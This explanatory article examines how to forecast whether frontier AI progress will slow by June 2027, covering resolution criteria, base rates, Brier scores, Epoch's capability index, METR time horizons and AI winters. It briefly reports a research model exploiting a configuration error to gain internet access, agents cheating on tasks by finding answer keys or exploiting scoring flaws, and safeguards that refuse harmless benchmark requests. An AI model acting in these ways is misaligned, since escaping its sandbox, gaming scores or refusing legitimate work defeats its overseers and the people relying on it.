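# Forecasting whether frontier AI progress will slow before a fixed date

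## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A forecast of an AI slowdown estimates the probability that frontier models will improve more slowly over some coming period than they have in the recent past. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of any model at the time. A slowdown is a drop in the rate of improvement, so capability can keep rising during one. When the period lasts only a few months to a year, few new frontier models appear in it, and the answer can depend on how the question defines its terms.

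A forecasting question that opens on 4 December 2026 and closes on 30 June 2027 might ask whether frontier AI progress will slow. People who answer it may have any of three events in mind. A measured slowdown is a fall, by the closing date, in the rate of improvement on a named measure. A company pause occurs when a developer announces that it has halted or delayed training, testing or release. A binding halt is one that governments impose by law or treaty, or that rival companies accept by formal agreement.

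### How the three readings come apart

These readings would give different answers for the events of autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

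Capability scores kept rising on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon behind them at 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the pre-Astra trend. By 19 November, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had matched that score, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

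A question about company pauses that covered those weeks would have resolved Yes, but one about the rate of improvement on the ECI would have resolved No. A question about a binding halt would also have resolved No, because OpenAI itself decided to stop and restart. The meaning of "pause" is open to dispute too. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* counts a capabilities pause only if frontier companies agree to it and it lasts at least a month. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, which is very short compared with the months of work behind a frontier model, so it is weak evidence on whether a longer pause would slow frontier progress.

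The distinction also divides people who want AI development to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asked the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, and added that progress "will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Even if Amodei got everything he asks for, a forecaster could still be unsure whether the question had resolved Yes, because a fall from very fast to fast progress may not show in any published score by June.

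The question needs a measure of progress because impressions are a poor substitute. On 19 August 2026, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, though he noted that there was no formal agreement to pause. Claude Opus 5.5 came out five weeks later.

AI progress can also appear to slow when it hasn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limiting companies' research inputs, such as computing power, from making them hold finished models for longer before release. Limiting inputs slows the growth of capability. Delaying releases doesn't, but it would still temporarily flatten an index that depends on public access.

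### From a training decision to a released model

Developers build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises a 2024 interview in which Amodei explained that it can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks or answers questions, and the developer rewards good results. Amodei described a form of RL in which human reviewers score the answers, but a program can also check whether the model solved a problem. The model then goes through internal tests and outside safety audits before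 its release, which may begin with a small group of customers.

The stage at which a company stops therefore determines when outsiders could notice. OpenAI's September pause came fairly late in the sequence, covering RL training and the internal use of its frontier models. Anthropic's latest delay comes at the very start, with the company announcing on 30 November 2026 that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident had prompted the change. If pretraining begins in January and takes several months, and RL and testing follow, the finished model may well arrive close to or after 30 June 2027. Until then, the scores will probably come from models that companies have already pretrained. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay,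 which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, but by no means all.

Finished models do not always reach the public, either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, quotes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic had also promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 but did not release it. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training the model, found that it performed well, and used it to generate training data for a smaller model instead of selling it. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from Understanding AI, presents that account alongside press reports of disappointing training runs. Outsiders could not tell from the missing release alone which account was correct.

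### Where the probabilities come from

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 43 cents, traders are treating the event as about 43% likely. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which is the main reason to take such prices seriously. This incentive is weaker for unlikely events. If a contract on a binding halt sells at 5 cents when the true chance is 2%, a trader who bets against the halt pays 95 cents for a contract worth 98 cents on average, and earns about 3% for locking the money up until June. A savings account might pay nearly as much at no risk, so prices for unlikely events can stay too high.

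Manifold works the same way but uses play money, so it is easy to open a market on almost anything, and users write questions that no exchange would list. They trade for reputation and amusement, and the person who created a market usually decides how it resolves.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus involve no trading. Participants enter a probability and revise it as news arrives, and the platform combines the entries and scores each person once the outcome is known. In an expert survey, a chosen group answers the same questions, often only once. Surveys reach people who would never open a trading account, and they can collect reasons as well as numbers. But respondents seldom lose anything by being wrong, and a survey conducted in spring cannot reflect an incident in July.

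### Base rates and hazard rates

A sensible starting point for any of the three readings is the base rate, or how often the event happened in comparable past periods. If something happened in two of the past ten years, its base rate is 20% a year. The base rate depends heavily on which periods are treated as comparable. It also depends on how the event is defined. OpenAI's September pause counts if any announced halt qualifies, but not if the halt must last a month.

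Base rates usually come per year, and the window here is shorter. The conversion goes through the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. If *h* is the hazard per year and *t* the length of the window in years, the chance of getting through the window without the event is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and so the probability of the event is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

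A yearly hazard of 10% gives about a 5% chance over six months. The window from 4 December to 30 June is 208 days, or 0.57 of a year, so the chance is slightly higher.

| Yearly hazard | Chance in six months | Chance from 4 December to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| 80% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Multiplying the yearly probability by the fraction of the year gives nearly the correct answer for rare events, but a much lower one for common events. For example, 80% times 0.57 is 46%, but the correct answer is 60%.

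The fact that an event has never happened does not justify giving it a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. With no events in ten years, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8% a year, which is just under 5% for the 208 days. The result depends heavily on how many years one counts, so it is more useful as a rough first figure than as an estimate.

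The formula assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful for pauses because one security incident can set off several decisions within weeks. It also suits events that happen at a single moment, such as an announcement or the signing of a law. A measured slowdown compares two rates, and a shorter window does not make it less likely in the same way. With only two or three new models, chance alone can make the trend look flatter or steeper than it is.

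### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance occurs. Nobody can check this on a single question. Calibration is also easier to achieve than usefulness, because someone who gives every question the base rate will be well calibrated if the base rate holds, but their forecasts will never show when the risk is higher than usual.

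The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best average score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average (0.81 the one time in ten that the event happens, 0.01 the other nine). A forecast of either 0% or 20% averages 0.10, which is worse.

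In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, two bettors who go by Remmelt and Marcus gave different odds that Remmelt would win. Remmelt put his chance at roughly a quarter, and Marcus put it at about 4%. If Remmelt loses, his forecast scores 0.0625 and Marcus's scores 0.0016, a gap of 0.06. If Remmelt wins, the scores are 0.56 and 0.92, a gap of 0.36. On a rare event, the more confident forecaster usually scores slightly better but occasionally scores much worse, so a run of months without the event is weak evidence about who was right.

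### What a usable question must fix

A forecast first needs resolution criteria, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls the small print on what counts as the event "happening". For a slowdown, the criteria need a measure, a threshold on it, a source for the figures, a closing date, and a way to settle ambiguous cases. If one of these is left open, differences in how forecasters interpret it can outweigh all their other disagreements. On a question about an AI-created song, a commenter at Astral Codex Ten asked whether a human composition with an AI singer would count, and gave estimates from 80% down to 5% depending on the answer.

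Thresholds have a similar effect. Solflare's *AI capability growth this year?* lists contracts on the top score any model will reach on LM Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers, before 1 January 2027. The listed chances were 99% for a score of 1500, 79% for 1550 and 43% for 1600. All three are forecasts of "capability growth", and the rules even specify which leaderboard setting to read the score from.

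Questions written in 2023 about a "stall" in AI show the value and limits of an explicit threshold. One was whether progress would stall for at least four years before the best accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, reached 100%. The suggested definition of a stall was less than 2% improvement in the best score over four years. A parallel question on hard programming problems used 1%. Readers can test such a rule against data, unlike "progress slows". But "2%" could mean percentage points or a proportion of the old score. A test with a maximum score also makes a stall inevitable near the top, because once the best model has 99%, no later model can gain two points, however much more capable it is. A rule that needs four years of data also cannot settle a question that closes in seven months.

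The source used to settle a question matters most when the question is about a company pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, so the company's own documents are the only evidence for the delay. A question writer can accept company statements as proof, which is workable but lets the company decide the outcome, or can restrict the question to things outsiders can observe. Remmelt and Marcus did the latter by tying their bet to the published revenue of prominent AI-related companies. The drawback is that a single company can collapse without a general crash. Marcus thought that if he lost, it would mostly be for this reason, with fraud or internal turmoil bringing down one of the companies.

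Anthropic's delay is also ambiguous on the day the question opens. The company announced it on 30 November, four days before the window, but the delay runs into January, and Amodei has said he will extend it if security work is not far enough along by then. The answer is Yes on the first day if any pause in force during the window counts. If the pause must be announced during the window, the answer is still open, and the question's writer has to say in advance whether an extension counts as a new pause.

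## What capability measures can show within a few months

A question about a measured slowdown would probably use one of two public measures, Epoch AI's index (the ECI) or METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Both measures work well over several years, but seven months yield few data points, and scores also move for reasons unrelated to the speed of progress.

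### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because every model scores close to zero at first and every new model scores close to 100% a few years later. To get around this, the ECI uses item response theory, which school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale, so the scores of a 2023 model and a 2026 model can be compared even if the two share few tests.

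In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark results, and gives each model a central score and a 90% interval. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

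Epoch AI's capability scale is arbitrary, so a score of 174 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which would let forecasters read a change in points per year as a change in the speed of progress. That equivalence is an assumption of the statistical model, and nobody can check it directly.

Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting a straight line through the models that set a record on release. From September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the line rises by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it. The recent rate is almost the same in both analyses, but neither includes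 the models of autumn 2026.

On 9 November 2026 the newer line stood at about 168, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The 90% range Epoch had published for the next record-setting model topped out at 173.9 on that date, so the score was unusual but not extraordinary. GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score within ten days, which makes a fluke less likely, although the two scores probably depend on many of the same tests.

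### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR measures horizons on more than a hundred software tasks. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, has AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. If the curve falls to 50% at tasks that take a person two hours, the agent's 50% horizon is two hours, however long the agent takes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes.

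Globaia, which charts METR's figures up to April 2026, puts the doubling time of horizons since 2023 at 129 days and the longest 50% horizon at roughly 17 hours. This closely matches the ECI. According to Epoch AI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was new, and at 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 130 days. But both measures are weighted towards tasks with answers that are easy to grade, and developers train their models on similar tasks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated measures.

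METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and frontier models have already passed that length. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would be about 62 hours on 4 December 2026 and about 190 hours on 30 June 2027. If the pace halved on 4 December, the June figure would be about 108 hours. The gap between 108 and 190 hours is a large difference in progress, but a test with few tasks longer than two working days cannot measure it.

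METR could add longer tasks, as it did in January 2026 with its Time Horizon 1.1 task suite. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which is good enough for measuring a trend over several years. Over a few months, though, changing the test could shift the estimates as much as progress in the models does. The ECI is therefore the more practical measure for a question that closes in June.

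### Half-year gains and gaps between records

The best score on the ECI rises in steps, because it changes only when a new model sets a record. The table of scores that Epoch AI drew up on 1 September 2026 gives these gains for each calendar half-year:

| Half-year | Best score at the start | Best score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 126.2 | 126.2 | 0.0 |
| January to June 2024 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 3.8 |
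| July to December 2024 | 130.0 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| January to June 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 147.5 | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

Epoch's straight line fits the whole period from September 2024 well, but someone comparing half-years in July 2025 would have concluded that progress had slowed by more than half. The gain in early 2025 looks small mainly because o1, a strong reasoning model, came out two weeks before the half-year began. The next two half-years were both close to the seven points that the line implies.

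Moving the boundary between half-years by one day can change the result from a slowdown to an acceleration. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and it beat the previous record by 6.6 points. If the boundaries are on the 12th of March and September, that jump counts towards the earlier half-year, and the gain falls from 10.1 points to 6.0. If they are on the 11th, the jump counts towards the later half-year, and the gain more than triples, from 3.5 points to 12.7.

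The time between records is a simpler statistic, and it got much shorter after GPT-4. That model led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until September 2026, the longest gap was 104 days, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. At that pace, the 208 days from 4 December to 30 June would contain about four new records.

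A window without any record would therefore be very unusual by recent standards. But a new record can be only slightly better than the old one. OpenAI's o3-pro raised the best score by 0.5 points and GPT-5 Pro by 0.3. Progress could slow sharply while companies kept setting records every seven weeks, so looking for a long gap would detect a near standstill but miss many slowdowns. Ordinary gaps can also feel like a slowdown. When Siegler called the frontier "sort of paused" in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 71 days, well short of o1's 104. By 9 November the best score had risen by more than 11 points.

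### Why scores move when the pace hasn't changed

The ECI was designed to solve the problem of benchmark saturation, but it can do so only while hard benchmarks remain. Epoch's methodology gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. According to the formula, a model that improves from 145.4 to 149.4 should gain 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 174 to 178 should gain only about 0.1 percentage points on ARC-AGI, less than one question on a 500-question test, and just over 2 percentage points on WeirdML.

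Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%. Under the formula, models score above 90% on ARC-AGI from an ECI of about 156 and on WeirdML from about 173, so neither result would count towards the four for a model at 174. Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, but the newest models will usually have the fewest results in the required range, and a question about a slowdown depends on those models. The requirement also shortens the window, because a model released in the last week of June may not have four such results by the closing date.

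The 90% intervals are already wide for the highest-scoring models. In the September table, Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and its central score is only 0.8 points above that of the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro. Differences between neighbouring models may be somewhat more certain than these intervals suggest, because part of the uncertainty comes from the models' distance from the two fixed scores and affects both models. Still, nobody could say with confidence whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was better.

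Old scores also change, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI edition and 153.1 in the September table. Larger revisions may be possible. Globaia notes that scores can shift by a few points, and its November chart puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126.2 in the September table. However, the chart may show a later version of GPT-4, which Epoch scores at 121.9. A question writer can remove part of the problem by taking the opening and closing scores from the same edition of the index, but the gain between them will still change if new benchmarks stretch the top of the scale.

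Other indices have had worse breaks. Globaia stopped using the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in November 2026 because version 5 re-scored only the newest models and no longer covered the full period since 2023. The Intelligence Index and the ECI also rank current models differently. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, while the ECI had it level with Claude Fable 5.2.

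Test conditions can also change a benchmark score when the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests, including harmless ones on benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators using the model through Anthropic's programming interface could either count a refusal as a failure or retry the task on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of tasks in its index. If Opus 4.8 solved 60% of those tasks, the choice between the two methods would change the score by almost five percentage points.

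A better harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and number of attempts, can also raise scores without any new training. If an agent cheats on a task by finding the answer key or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, the evaluator can count a success, count a failure or drop the task. A time horizon near the ceiling depends on a handful of very long tasks, so a few such decisions could move it considerably. Evaluators can defend any of these policies, but switching policies during the window would make progress appear to speed up or slow down.

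Companies also choose which results to publish and may leave out unflattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. This helps less if developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

### Models that companies hold back

Public measures cover the models that outsiders can test, and these aren't always a company's best. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, whereas only approved organisations can use Mythos. The safeguards may affect Fable's results a great deal on a cybersecurity benchmark but little on a mathematics one. Nobody could check this independently for the earlier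 Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would not affect a measurement of speed. If the public frontier always trailed the private one by four months, it would be almost five points lower at 14 points a year, but it would rise at the same rate. Only a change in the delay distorts the result. If *r* is the true rate of progress per day, *w* the length of the window in days and Δ the number of days by which the delay grows, then

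public gain = *r* × (*w* − Δ)

If the delay before public release grows by 104 days over a 208-day window, the public gain halves, just as it would if progress had slowed by half. If the delay shrinks by 104 days, progress would appear 50% faster.

This calculation assumes that every leading company delays by the same amount. One company's delay matters much less when a rival is close. If Anthropic had kept Claude Fable 5.2 to itself, the public record would still have reached 174 within ten days, through GPT-6.2 Astra.

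Evaluators with inside access can detect changes that don't show up in public data. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, the company's models had improved on Anthropic's own version of the ECI by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. When METR added other companies' models, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was catching up, in which case the lower figure is more accurate for the frontier as a whole.

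Scores from Anthropic's version of the index are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and has few results in common with the public data, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. A forecasting question can use either series, but it has to use the same one for the starting and final scores.

### What could show by 30 June 2027

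At the rate of 15 points a year from Epoch's earlier analysis, the best ECI score would rise by about 8.5 points between 4 December and 30 June. If the rate halved on 4 December, the score would rise by about 4.3 points. A six-week delay to the whole frontier would reduce the 8.5-point rise by about 1.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from a one-point revision of the index. Anthropic's pretraining delay alone probably won't reduce it that much by June.

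Halving the rate of progress would reduce the gain over the window by 4.3 points. That difference should be visible if the frontier starts near its trend, but if 174 is still the record when the window opens on 4 December, the best score will be about five points above Epoch's September trend line. Extending that line to 30 June gives 176.9, so a frontier that returned to its old trend would gain 2.9 points in the window, less than the 4.3 it would gain if it kept its lead and slowed to half speed.

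| What happens from 4 December | Gain by 30 June | Best score on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at 15 points a year | 8.5 | 182.5 |
| Progress continues, but the frontier loses six weeks | 6.8 | 180.8 |
| The rate halves | 4.3 | 178.3 |
| The frontier returns to the September trend line | 2.9 | 176.9 |

The answer can therefore depend on the resolution rule. If a question counts the points gained during the window, it may resolve Yes because one very good model came out in November. If it compares the June score with the September trend line, it may resolve No even if the rate has halved, because a June score of 178.3 would still be above the line. Which error is more likely depends on whether the November scores were high by chance or the start of a steeper trend. A steeper trend is plausible, because two companies reached 174 within ten days and METR found faster progress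 inside Anthropic. But few models have come out since the apparent change, and a one-time jump would produce the same scores.

### The chance that the question resolves Yes

A forecaster has to combine the probability of a real slowdown with the probability that the measure shows it. Let *S* be a real slowdown during the window, *d* the chance that the measure shows it by the closing date, and *f* the chance of a false alarm, in which the measure shows a slowdown that hasn't happened. Then

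P(Yes) = P(*S*) · *d* + (1 − P(*S*)) · *f*

Suppose that a real slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, that the measure would show it 40% of the time, and that the measure would show a slowdown 5% of the time when there isn't one. The chance of a real slowdown that the measure shows is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The question therefore has a 12% chance of resolving Yes, and a third of that chance comes from false alarms.

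Epoch's September table offers a rough check on *d* and *f*. The period from 12 September 2024 to 1 September 2026 contains 512 windows of 208 days. If the whole period is one steady trend, as Epoch treats it, any window that crosses a "slowdown" threshold is a false alarm. Halving each window's gain simulates a slowdown that begins on the first day, and cutting it by a quarter simulates one that begins halfway through. The last column below applies the formula with a 20% chance of a real slowdown, equally likely to begin at either point.

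| Yes if the gain is below | False alarms | Shown if the rate halves on day one | Shown if the rate halves midway | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2% | 49% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 points | 6% | 73% | 15% | 14% |
| 7 points | 15% | 100% | 68% | 29% |

With a threshold of five points, the results are close to the example's 0.4 and 0.05. The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the 512 windows overlap heavily and fewer than four separate windows fit in the data. Even so, the table shows that moving the threshold from four points to seven raises the probability of Yes from 7% to 29% without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about AI.

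The false-alarm rate, *f*, is probably too low for this window. At the five-point threshold, all the false alarms began within 25 days of the release of o1 or o3, each of which was less than two points above the trend line. This window opens on 4 December, 25 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which was about six points above the line. Raising *f* from 0.05 to 0.15 in the original example increases the probability of Yes from 12% to 20%, and false alarms then account for 60% of that 20%.

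The outcome will also be weaker evidence about the real pace of progress than many people will assume. With the original numbers, a Yes raises the probability that progress really slowed from 20% to 67%, but a No lowers it only to 14%, because the measure misses most slowdowns that begin late. Forecasters should also differ less on the question than on whether progress will really slow. A forecaster who gives a real slowdown a 10% chance should put Yes at 8.5%, and one who gives it 50% should put Yes at only 22.5%.

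## How often progress has slowed before

The examples above assumed a 20% chance of a real slowdown. A forecaster can replace that assumption with a base rate by counting how often progress slowed in comparable cases, but it is hard to decide which cases are comparable (the reference class problem). Last century's busts in AI research, the years since language models took off and the history of other technologies are all reasonable choices. Depending on the choice, the chance of a slowdown in the 208 days to 30 June ranges from about 2% to more than 50%.

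### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. Many histories list two, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000.

Before the AI winter of the 1970s, a few government agencies paid for most AI research. The US government cut its support for machine translation after an expert committee concluded in 1966 that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government stopped funding the field at most universities. That year, the US Congress also barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use.

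These cuts may have hurt only the largest laboratories. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, found that the AI interest group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Whether AI slowed in this period therefore depends on whether we measure ARPA's spending or the size of the field, and neither measures what AI programs could do.

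The bust of the late 1980s is much less disputed. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules to a narrow task such as configuring a computer order. Companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). The market for specialised computers that ran AI software, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed first, within a year in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. At the end of 1987, the Pentagon agency, by then called DARPA, abandoned its project to build a self-driving vehicle, and it later moved its computing money elsewhere, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024).

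Expert systems faded over several years. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, the best-known user, had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules by 1989. By Senator's count, five of the 16 papers at a conference for working AI applications still had "expert" in the title in 1994, but only one of 17 did in 1995.

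Measured performance sometimes kept improving steadily through the winter. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and finds fairly regular progress, including during the winter. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and coincided with a change in the test hardware. Chess is a narrow test, but DARPA's work on speech recognition also went well while its other AI projects disappointed. A forecaster who expected the loss of funding to show up quickly in performance scores could easily have been wrong.

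Some researchers foresaw the bust years ahead, but not its timing. At a panel in the summer of 1984, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott described an "AI Winter" five years away in which start-ups failed, large companies lost interest and funding dried up. He did not think this, or even a milder version, was very likely. Roger Schank said it might happen if companies hired people with little AI training, got poor results and complained to senior officials. DARPA's representative expected government funding to continue because such programmes are hard to start but tend to last once started.

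The funding continued for about three years. A forecasting question on whether a winter would begin within 208 days, reopened each time it closed, would have resolved No at least four times before 1987. McDermott's warning would have looked worse each time, although he had described the eventual bust quite accurately.

### Claims of a slowdown since GPT-4

In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the technology had reached a plateau and that he did not expect GPT-5 to be much better. The ECI did show a plateau at the time. GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by only about 0.3 points. During a 208-day question opened at the end of October 2023, the best score would have risen by less than four points.

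That would have counted as a slowdown under all three thresholds in the previous section, but they suit the later trend of 14 points a year. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, even a normal gain would have been only 3.4 points. Gates's forecast about the technology took longer to prove wrong. The first strong evidence against it came 11 months after the interview, when o1-mini beat the record by 6.6 points. GPT-5 eventually scored almost 24 points more than GPT-4.

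A second round of claims of a slowdown began in November 2024. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many readers took these reports to mean that progress in AI as a whole had stalled.

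The claim about pretraining held up fairly well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it did not beat o1's record ECI score. But the claim about AI as a whole failed within six weeks, when the release of o1 completed the largest half-year gain in Epoch's table. Developers had found a second source of improvement in reinforcement learning, so the best models could keep improving even if pretraining stalled. A forecaster who interpreted the November reports correctly could still have been wrong about the best available model.

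GPT-5 was on trend when it was released on 7 August 2025, but it disappointed many people. It scored about 150, which matches Epoch's September 2026 trend line extended back to that day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 overhyped and underwhelming. Senator noted that the release had made people more sceptical that larger models alone would lead to human-level AI. GPT-5 felt like a small step because other models had already supplied 21.3 of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

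By the end of 2025, the best score had risen by another 5.1 points, close to what the trend implied for those five months. On 30 December, Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, forecast "little slowdown" and gave a 90% chance that AI agents would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by the end of March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, when it could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time.

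Fitting a curve to the data did not solve the problem. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons:

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the model's release date, σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. An S-curve is at half its final height at its steepest point, so the fit implied that horizons would never exceed twice the curve's value on that date. The team acknowledged that a plateau was not certain. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, shows the next model far above the curve.

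The essay compares this with official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that installations would level off, even as they kept growing. Growth has to level off eventually, but forecasters can't infer from that when it will. Accelerations are also hard to identify. *Straight lines on graphs* estimates that METR's trend rests on about 20 effective data points, too few to reliably distinguish a change of trend from noise.

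### Plateaus and jumps in other technologies

Progress in other technologies has often stopped for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 series, including land speed records, tractor efficiency and the power of particle accelerators. They contain 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years and 18 plateaus averaging 21 years, or roughly one plateau for every 26 years of progress. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye, and none was shorter than five years. If a plateau of that kind began in January 2027, nobody could confirm it by June.

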